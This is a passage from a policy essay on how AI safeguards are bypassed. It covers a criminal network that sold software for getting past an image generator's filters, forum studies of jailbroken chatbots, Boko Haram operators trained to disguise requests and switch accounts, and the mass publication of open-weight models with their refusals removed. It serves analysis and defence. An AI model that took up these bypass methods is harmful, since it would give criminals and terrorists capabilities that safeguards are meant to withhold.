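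Lin and colleagues argue that these services let people with limited technical skill carry out complicated attacks. Their tests offer only partial support, because they measured the quality of the answers rather than what an unskilled customer could do with them. The researchers sent 31 malicious requests to each service and checked, among other things, whether the code compiled and whether security software flagged it. Some services did well, but code that compiles may still not do what the buyer wants, and a beginner would have to recognise the problem and fix it.

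### Storm-2139

Customers need much less skill to use a service that sells pictures, because anyone can see whether a picture is what they wanted. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. The court unsealed the case in January, and Microsoft named four developers the next month, as reported in Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025). They appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

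Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote software to bypass the safeguards. The providers adapted it and supplied it, often in tiers with different prices and levels of service, to users, who made the images. In the terms used for other bypasses, the creators were finders who also began the packaging, and the providers finished the packaging and distributed the software.

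The network's members collected login credentials that Microsoft's legitimate customers had left exposed online, and used them to give buyers access to paid AI services at someone else's expense. They also supplied software that got requests past an image generator's safeguards, with detailed instructions. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated "thousands of harmful images", including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

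Some users seem not to have wanted the bypass. Microsoft sued seven people as users and accused four of making abusive images. It said the other three had broken into its systems but did not appear to have made anything that violated its rules. They may have wanted only free access to an expensive service. The number of people who use a service like this can therefore overstate the number who want its bypass. The only figure for this service's size comes from an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers. The sender, who may have been a rival member, claimed that one part of the network had more than 3,500 users.

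Microsoft based its case partly on section 1201 of the DMCA, the law the film studios had used against DeCSS. The court let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on. Members then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of a strong deterrent. The reaction is good evidence that the members were frightened, but Microsoft gave no figures for use of the service before and after the seizure. Booter operators were also frightened, and some left the market, but attack numbers recovered within weeks.

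### What forum members did with jailbroken chatbots

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) looked for evidence that AI was helping beginners commit cybercrime. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2019 booter study. The team searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for AI-related words, and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

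That number overstates the amount of AI discussion, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", which also have meanings unrelated to AI. When the researchers had a language model sort the threads, it put 97% of them outside its categories for using AI to write code, so they relied mainly on reading. Two people analysed 3,203 threads, some of them chosen at random, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

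Forum members talked a great deal about WormGPT and similar products, but mostly to ask for free access or speculate about the future of hacking. People who tried the products often said they weren't much use. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully to learn or to build working tools. When one well-known service closed, people claiming to be its developers wrote that it had only ever been an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get equal or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

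Forums already circulated ready-made, tested attack scripts that beginners could run without understanding them. This was easier than using a chatbot, which might write a new script but required the user to know what to ask for and notice when the answer was wrong. Experienced programmers could do both, so they got more out of chatbots. They mostly used standard chatbots for routine programming, which needs no jailbreak.

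Sellers of ready-made tools are still in business. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes RaccoonO365, whose kits imitated Microsoft's emails and sign-in pages. The kits helped criminals steal at least 5,000 logins before Microsoft acted against RaccoonO365 in September 2025. A year later, according to Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026), the company and its partners disrupted a Chinese-language group of phishing-kit operators and the marketplace that supplied them.

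Many beginners had also joined the forums to meet other hackers and earn their respect, and they had little interest in learning from a chatbot. Some members complained when others filled the forums with AI-written posts.

AI made more difference in businesses that already depended on producing large amounts of text and images. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, run fake social media accounts and keep up conversations in romance scams. Even there, they reported that they still had to do a lot of work by hand and that their profits fell as others did the same.

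### Whether the safeguards made the difference

From late 2024, forum members increasingly complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within a week or even days. Some fell back on open-weight models, whose makers cannot change a downloaded copy, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to keep beginners from using chatbots for crime on a large scale, though skilled people can get around them.

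This is in slight tension with their other main finding. If beginners gained almost nothing from chatbots without safeguards, then safeguards can't have been their main obstacle. One possible explanation is that the criminal chatbots often used weak or outdated models, so safeguards still kept beginners away from the better ones. The forums don't directly show how much beginners would have achieved with an unrestricted leading model.

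The evidence is clearer for sexual images. In 2023 one seller on the forums offered to turn photographs of women into fake nudes for $1 each, or 90 for $75. Customers would have had little reason to pay if ordinary image generators had done this on request. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices as a measure of how well safeguards work. They contrast this trade with early 2026, when users needed neither a bypass nor a seller because Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced sexual images of real people with few restrictions.

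### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The collection covers almost four years, but 44% of the threads come from the final seven months. Interest in AI had clearly grown, though the search words were so broad that the total is a poor measure of how much.

The main change was that many forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for programming from January, as legitimate programmers were doing. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it without expertise. Others finished a project with AI but found that nobody would pay for it.

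Jailbreaking remained a major topic, but the methods became more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that AI companies were having some success in blocking jailbreaks. If so, jailbreaks had become harder to use as well as to find, as happened with later iPhones. Sellers also began offering new services, such as removing the watermarks that AI companies put on images. Fraud increased too, with sellers taking money for access to Claude that they did not have.

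The researchers read only 575 threads for this update, far fewer than for the original study. That was enough to notice a new habit spreading across the forums, but they could easily have missed a few beginners who were doing well.

### What the forums could miss

Forums tend to make a tool look less useful than it is, because people who succeed at a crime have good reasons to keep quiet, while people who fail ask for help. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if AI were giving beginners new abilities, somebody would be selling tools or guides based on it. They found no serious malicious software on sale that included a language model, and no market for using AI to run booters.

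That is a reasonable answer for specialised tools, which sellers have good reason to advertise. It works less well for people who get help directly from a mainstream chatbot, because they have nothing to sell and need to buy only an ordinary subscription. The market could also be elsewhere, since the archive consists largely of forums that anyone can join, and monitoring companies have found that jailbreak sellers now use Telegram and private messages. Hughes and colleagues accept that the forums may be losing importance but expect any major change to show up there eventually.

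The study also leaves out large criminal organisations and governments, where later reports describe more serious use. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) finds North Korean groups expanding their use of AI, some much more than others. These groups are experienced, so the report does not contradict the forum study, but it shows how little the forums reveal about the most capable attackers. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes attackers who used an AI-based tool to break into servers faster. This is closer to a packaged attack that others could reuse, but experienced intruders would also benefit from the speed.

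The most direct challenge to the forum study is a paid service that analyses email inboxes to prepare for fraud. A Microsoft executive described it at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026). Finding a payment worth intercepting among thousands of messages takes patience and some knowledge of business, and the service's customers would need less of both. Microsoft linked the service to more than 10,000 organisations, but those are presumably victims, and a handful of customers could account for all of them.

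## How Boko Haram members were taught to get past chatbot safeguards

Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher specialising in technology and terrorism, found that Boko Haram chose who learned to use chatbots, paid for the accounts and had a few trained people ask questions for everyone else. Most of the beginners on cybercrime forums, who seem to have got little out of jailbroken chatbots, were working alone.

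Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria with two rival factions, the Islamic State-aligned Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published Juelich's study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, on 10 July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Between them, they described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that their accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and that one man could also speak about 2025.

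### From foreign trainers to fighters

Islamic State operatives began training ISWAP members in about 2023, in several places and online, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. At one session, trainers used a projector to show 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory how to question and jailbreak a chatbot. A former commander recalled that this was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo, according to Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, so at least some of the trainees started with almost no knowledge of the technology. Former JAS members said their faction was also trained, but by different jihadist contacts.

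Besides teaching technique, the trainers brought laptops with encryption software and virtual private networks, which hide where a user is connecting from. They or their contacts outside Nigeria also helped set up accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. When a chatbot refused to answer, the trainees could go back to the trainers for help.

Former members said they got past refusals by disguising the purpose of a request or switching to another chatbot or account. One commander called the restrictions manageable. Juelich, in a passage quoted by ADF Magazine, says more cautiously that users got past "some safeguards".

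The continuing help matters because individual jailbreaks often stop working. When one did, the trainees had somebody to ask, much as customers of a criminal chatbot service rely on its seller.

Both factions then created special AI units, which ASIS International says had five to 20 people each. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, describes a JAS unit of 23 people who worked in a solar-powered room. The units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. They asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained some of the commanders.

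Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. They passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a chatbot and sent back an answer. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) explains that leaders limited access to trusted operators and certain ranks to keep control. Specialists probably had freer access, since bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them as they worked, according to the Al Jazeera article.

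In this chain, different people supplied the skills that a lone user would need. The trainers taught members how to use the bypasses, and the engineers and bomb-makers in the units already had much of the domain skill. A fighter at the end of the chain could benefit from an answer without either skill. It is less clear who found the bypasses. The trainers may have worked some out themselves or learned them from the internet. The Al Jazeera article also describes an online forum where Islamic State supporters taught one another to get past chatbot safeguards, but it doesn't link that forum to the trainers who went to Nigeria.

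### Why private teaching is harder to see

Anyone who came across a jailbreak on r/ChatGPTJailbreak could copy it within seconds. The trainers in Nigeria had to travel to territory that ISWAP controlled and could teach only a few dozen people at a time. This spread the bypass slowly, but far more people would have benefited from it than learned it. If 20 operators each answered questions for 50 fighters, a thousand people would have used the chatbots indirectly, while the companies would have seen perhaps a few dozen accounts.

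Private teaching also leaves little for outsiders to find. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that researchers had mostly followed Boko Haram's use of AI through online forums and Telegram groups, and that until recently experts thought such groups used it largely for propaganda. Forums and Telegram groups would show propaganda, which is meant to be seen, but not lessons taught in private. Juelich's study appeared about three years after the training started. By contrast, Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism organisation, infiltrated the supporters' forum and read what its members were sharing.

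Boko Haram's leaders appear to have restricted access mainly to control their own members, but the secrecy probably also helped the group's jailbreaks last longer, as it did for the Discord users who kept their prompts off public sites.

HSToday argues that the units make the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. That seems right if a single operator leaves or dies, because the others can train a replacement. But an organisation that sends all its questions through a few people depends on those people, their laptops and whoever pays for the subscriptions. A company that closed the right accounts could cut off many fighters at once, though perhaps not for long, because the units had prepared for this by keeping accounts on several platforms.

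Juelich thinks other Islamic State affiliates have probably received similar training, because the organisation regularly passes technical knowledge between its branches. This is an inference, as everyone she interviewed came from Boko Haram. The JAS accounts support it slightly, since they suggest that more than one group of jihadists was teaching these methods. However, ASIS International notes that the report describes Boko Haram as unusually adaptable, so other groups may have made less use of any training they received.

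### How much the chatbots helped

Former members said chatbots helped them make more powerful explosives and better coordinate attacks by smaller groups of fighters. They also used chatbots to identify captured weapons and to work out what had gone wrong after an attack. Juelich did not measure how much any of this improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that AI enabled attacks that Boko Haram could not otherwise have carried out.

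One passage that ASIS International quotes from the report seems to go further, saying that improvements in several areas together "enabled complex operations", such as drone attacks on several sites at once. But the accompanying example, which involves recruits with aviation knowledge and information about airport security, seems to illustrate how different uses of AI could reinforce one another, and may not describe anything Boko Haram did.

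In the best-known example of chatbot help, soldiers had dug a trench around a base, and ISWAP fighters who had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film asked a chatbot how to do the same. Mechanics modified the motorcycles, the fighters practised, and a former member said that they could jump the trench the next time they attacked. It is hard to measure how much the chatbot helped, because the idea came from the film and the fighters still needed mechanics and a lot of practice. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Those deaths fit poorly with a former commander's claim, quoted in Aleke's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, that "Trial-and-error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

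The motorcycle question probably did not need a jailbreak either. Chatbots routinely answer questions about vehicles, and they routinely give much of the advice on repairs and logistics too. Better safeguards would do little about these requests unless a company could tell who was asking. The explosives requests are the clearest evidence of a successful bypass, as Juelich told AFP.

The improvement in Boko Haram's explosives could have causes other than chatbots. Juelich finds that knowledge of AI spread between jihadist groups along the same routes that had long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics. If foreign experts were visiting or advising the factions in the same years, they may be responsible for some of the gains that former members attribute to chatbots. The bomb-makers were also gaining experience. A person can accurately report consulting a chatbot and then building a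 bigger bomb, yet be wrong about how much the chatbot helped.

Juelich told AFP that the chance to ask specific questions and get step-by-step instructions was new. This is plausible, especially for someone repairing an unfamiliar weapon with no expert nearby. It would explain why members valued chatbots even if they could have got the same answers from a patient internet search or an experienced bomb-maker.

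### How far to trust the interviews

All this evidence comes from people's memories. Juelich had no saved conversations to confirm what anyone typed or what the chatbots answered. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, while France 24 says the latest took place in mid-2025. Either way, some people were recalling training sessions from a year or two earlier. Former members may also have exaggerated the group's sophistication, or preferred to describe a bomb as the chatbot's work rather than their own.

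There are still good reasons to take the interviews seriously. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she told France 24 that it took a lot of trust to get people to talk. She averaged about two interviews per person, so she had some chance to revisit earlier answers. Members of two rival factions also described similar units despite having had different trainers. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research.

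The testimony is more convincing about how the factions organised their use of AI than about what they gained from it. A former commander would know whether he attended a training session, who brought the laptops and which ranks could use them, but he would be much less able to judge how a bomb would have performed without the chatbot's advice.

An earlier analysis by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found that none of the public cases seemed to show generative AI giving terrorists capabilities that would have been hard to get by other means. Juelich's study adds a much larger case but doesn't really overturn that conclusion, because she did not test what the group could have done without AI.

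*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why terrorist groups tend to be cautious about new technology. Guns and several types of bomb, which accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, are dependable. Many groups are also short of money and technical staff, and experimenting can expose them to intelligence agencies. The Boko Haram training programme would have reduced several of these obstacles, because the Islamic State provided the equipment and had already done some of the experimenting. Boko Haram was also adopting AI fairly conservatively, using it to improve guns, bombs and tactics it already knew.

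### The companies' replies

Juelich briefed Google and Anthropic before publication. OpenAI said the uses Juelich described violated its policies, and Google and Anthropic said their models had protections designed to refuse dangerous requests. According to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, Google also disputed the findings. Its spokesman, Karl Ryan, said its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse".

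The study relies on what former members remembered, so it is unclear which responses Google's experts could have reviewed. If the experts saw only the descriptions in the interviews, a lack of detail there would be weak evidence of what the chatbots wrote. The companies may have records that could show this, but they would first have to identify the accounts, and the trainers had supplied software that makes this difficult.

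AI companies also generally replied that their newer models have stronger safeguards. This may well be true, but Juelich did not test it. ASIS International doubts the claim, partly because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that most companies' safety commitments had weakened since 2025. But a company's chatbot could become harder to jailbreak even as its commitments weakened, so direct tests are better evidence.

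In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a test of more than two dozen leading models, using thousands of prompts based on real terrorism cases. The models fully refused 57% of the prompts. They declined about 80% of those about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. The low refusal rate for chemical weapons is worrying because some former Boko Haram members said their group had considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI remained conventional. However, when a model doesn't fully refuse, its answer may still be too vague or inaccurate to help an attacker.

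An 80% refusal rate also gives less protection against a group that uses several chatbots. If six chatbots each refused 80% of requests, and their refusals were independent, all six would refuse only about 26% (0.8 to the power of 6), and the group would get some kind of answer to the other 74%. The chatbots probably refuse many of the same requests, so the share answered would be lower than 74%. Even so, one company's improvements may make little difference to a group that can easily switch to another's product.

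More recent tests have also found weaknesses. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October that three in five models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test. In November, ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported on a test of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Juelich wants companies to test their models against trained groups whose members share methods, change accounts and try again after a refusal.

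## Open-weight models released with their safeguards removed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose internal parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, but one person can remove the refusals and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. A company that finds a terrorist using its chatbot can close the account, but it has no way to cut off someone running a downloaded model.

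An open-weight model released with its safeguards removed is the closest AI counterpart to a cracked game. Installing one takes no more skill than installing an ordinary model, and users don't have to word their requests cleverly. It is also a clear case of "break once, break everywhere", because one person can remove the safeguards for everyone who downloads the altered model. The developer can protect its next model better but cannot recall or repair the copies people already have.

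Developers have even less legal control than game publishers. Denuvo could at least sue the cracker voices38, whereas many open-weight models come with licences that let anyone modify and republish them. It helps developers slightly that an old model loses some of its appeal as better ones appear, but an accurate answer about explosives does not go out of date.

### Cheaper to alter, easier to copy

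In 2024 a research team removed most of the safeguards from a large model for less than $200, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). The work required some understanding of how models function until late 2025, when a programmer released a free tool that automates it. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the head of an AI security company says that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do what once took a senior employee at a leading lab.

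The tool quickly increased the number of altered models being published. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) estimates that people published about 89 new ones a month before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Unlike a modchip, the tool lets someone who doesn't understand the method alter a newly released model and supply it to everyone else.

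Other people then compress the altered models so that they run on ordinary computers, much as repackers do with cracked games. By March 2026, 10a Labs had found 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Most people who alter models publish only one, but three accounts are responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The people behind two of those accounts say they belong to the same team.

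These numbers are approximate because the researchers had an AI model sort the search results and did not check its sorting against human judgements. Other counts differ mainly because they cover different things. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained software to identify models without safeguards, using each model's description and the models and data it was built on. The software had identified 11,598 by July 2025. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. However, the list includes models that their developers released with few or no safeguards. Seven of these, from Mistral and EleutherAI, account for about 73 million downloads, or roughly 40% of the study's total, so its download figures are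 a poor guide to the demand for models whose safeguards were removed.

Sokhansanj gives a better estimate of that demand. He found 8,608 model pages on Hugging Face by September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. For comparison, a single popular Alibaba model had 38.4 million. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of the models may never have had safeguards removed, and the download count includes repeats.

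Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads. The article's abstract attributes a similar share to the top 5% of accounts, but that would be 65 accounts, and their share must be at least 85.8% because the top 20 alone served that much.

Nobody knows how many people use these models, because they can run without an internet connection. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters) describes a survey that found thousands of servers running open models, hundreds of them with safeguards removed. A survey of servers would miss anyone using a model on a laptop at home.

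Software built on altered models gives some idea of what people want them for. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. General chatbots made up 37%, and only nine programs were dedicated malware generators. New programs began appearing faster in mid-2025, months before the tool for altering models came out. 10a Labs thinks this was because models had become easier to install, which suggests that a shortage of altered models had not been holding users back.

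### What altered models will answer

Sokhansanj also tested whether the models did what their publishers promised. He sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs gives 74.1% for the altered models, citing a preprint of the same study.) For requests classed as harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

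Scoring errors can't explain a difference this large. An AI model judged whether each answer complied with the request, and its judgment matched Sokhansanj's in 299 of 300 sampled cases. But the five unaltered models did not include the originals of all 20 altered models, and one of the five already complied with 39% of requests. Some prompts also tested adherence to Chinese rules on subjects such as social stability, so an "unsafe" answer was not always dangerous.

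Lin and colleagues got a similar result with 55 requests. Models without safeguards answered 69% of them, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. For requests involving malicious software, the figures were 89% and 30%. The researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so the figures could include nonsense. However, two AI models also rated the answers from models without safeguards as much more harmful.

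Neither study tested whether a person could follow the answers successfully. This limitation matters most for small models. Sokhansanj found that altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as models five times their size, but a small model's answers may still reflect less knowledge of the subject.

### Hardware and the months between open and closed models

The most common altered models in Sokhansanj's collection have about 8 billion parameters and take up about 16 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a mid-range gaming graphics card. The most capable open models are much larger and need expensive servers. Cybercrime forum members were unimpressed by the open models they tried.

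However, the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent estimate, based on how long open models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. By this measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

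The gap is wider for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap at the upper end of that range for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index at the time.

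These figures apply to people who can afford to run the largest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an earlier finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within a year. A home user with a gaming computer may therefore be up to a year behind, while someone who rents servers is perhaps three to seven months behind.

The lag between closed and open models delays misuse of a new ability but does not prevent it. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, an open model will probably have it by the summer, and removing the safeguards takes little extra time. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and on August 31 a startup in Palo Alto launched a version without many of the usual safeguards, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026).

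A model that is months behind the most capable ones can still be dangerous. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser through known flaws. Firefox's developers had published fixes for these flaws but had not yet delivered them to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Because the researchers were specialists, the experiment shows what the model can do when experts use it, but provides little evidence of what beginners could do with it.

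The delay before open-weight models catch up with the newest closed models is most valuable in computer security, where companies can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed in a few months. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for guarding later steps in making a weapon instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

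Paid services can also remove the hardware barrier. One company commissioned an altered model, which it says refuses only 2.2% of requests, and sells access to it over the internet. Customers do not need a powerful computer, but they depend on the seller, as WormGPT's customers did. Closing this service would not remove its model because, according to 10a Labs, volunteers have already published 73 repackaged versions on Hugging Face.

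### What hosting sites and developers have tried

Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face acts on altered models only after users report them. They found that 16.5% of the models in their collection were labeled unsuitable for some audiences but remained available to download. A third had also spread to at least one of five other hosting sites.

Removing the original upload of an altered model achieves little if other accounts have copied it. 10a Labs therefore regards the few large repackagers as the narrowest point in the supply chain. One of the three biggest, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They write that its models persist as copies elsewhere, but they don't say how many survived, or whether the site or the account's owner took the account's models down. Even if most disappeared, another volunteer could take over because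 the work is largely automatic.

A stricter policy would also be hard to define. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, says that hosting sites can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes". But most altered models are general-purpose chatbots that have only stopped refusing requests. The developer of the tool for altering models told NPR that he was preparing to keep the tool available if hosting sites began removing altered models.

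Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, so far with little success. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one.

A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, so removing the refusals exposes the knowledge. If the model never learned how to make a biological weapon, there is much less to expose. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) says that such filtering makes a model about ten times more resistant to tampering. But the improvement starts from a low base. According to the paper, current techniques withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile retraining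 (each a small adjustment to the model's parameters), or a couple of hundred at best.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI filtered some material on chemical and biological weapons out of their training data. It also retrained a copy to be as dangerous as it could, and judged that the result remained below its threshold for high risk. This test is sensible because OpenAI can't recall the models once they are released, but it can only cover the methods available at the time.

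Filtering training data also works only for knowledge that a developer can separate from useful subjects. A model trained without text about nerve agents can still be a good programming assistant. But a model that learns to write good software also learns most of what it needs to write malicious software, and a model that can draft business emails can also draft fraudulent ones.

### Whether the benefits justify the release

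In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications, set out the main arguments for open weights. Open weights let researchers with little money study and improve advanced models, they reduce the market power of a few large companies, and they let people use AI without sending private data to anyone. The agency also warned that open weights could help non-experts with chemical or biological weapons, partly because altered versions are easy to distribute. It recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them at that stage.

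Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of users whom commercial services might neglect. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. These users need to be able to change a model or run it where its developer can't monitor it, though they don't need it to explain how to build a bomb. The same freedoms let other people remove the model's safeguards.

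Some people also have good reasons to want an altered model. Security researchers need to study attacks, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. AI companies could serve some of them by offering less restricted models to vetted experts, but the companies would then decide who qualified. The developer of the alteration tool objects to this, and told NPR that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever".

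Evidence of harm from altered text models is still mostly anecdotal. NPR mentions a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack in New York. Nobody can check what the model answered, or whether an ordinary search would have worked as well. The evidence is stronger for image models. Casper says that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because the models run offline, where there are few opportunities for moderation. The counts of altered models leave out image generators, where the harm is clearest.

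Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have done little about the Chinese models that many people now alter. According to 10a Labs, the share of new altered models based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has stayed close to half since then. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers believe China's embrace of open weights is helping it catch up with the United States. Chinese developers therefore have a commercial and national interest in continuing to release open-weight models.

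## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 worldwide, three days after releasing it, because the US government had learned of a way past the model's safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone in a day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. As far as anyone has reported, only some company researchers and officials knew about the Fable 5 bypass at the time, whereas DeCSS and the early ChatGPT jailbreaks had reached thousands of people before they caused alarm.

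### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive computer security. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

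After hearing about Amazon's report, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

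The order was an export control, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes it as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned other developers that they might now need ways to establish who their users are.

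Anthropic called the bypass "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence", while the administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's published timeline mentions no company other than Amazon and no request before the department acted.

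Talks lasted more than two weeks. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

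### Whether the bypass mattered

The government's worry was reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so only those safeguards kept the public from these abilities. If Amazon's researchers could get past them within days of the release, a foreign intelligence service might too, and might get further.

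Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had not reached those abilities. It gave the same material to weaker models, and many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could still do with a Chinese model.

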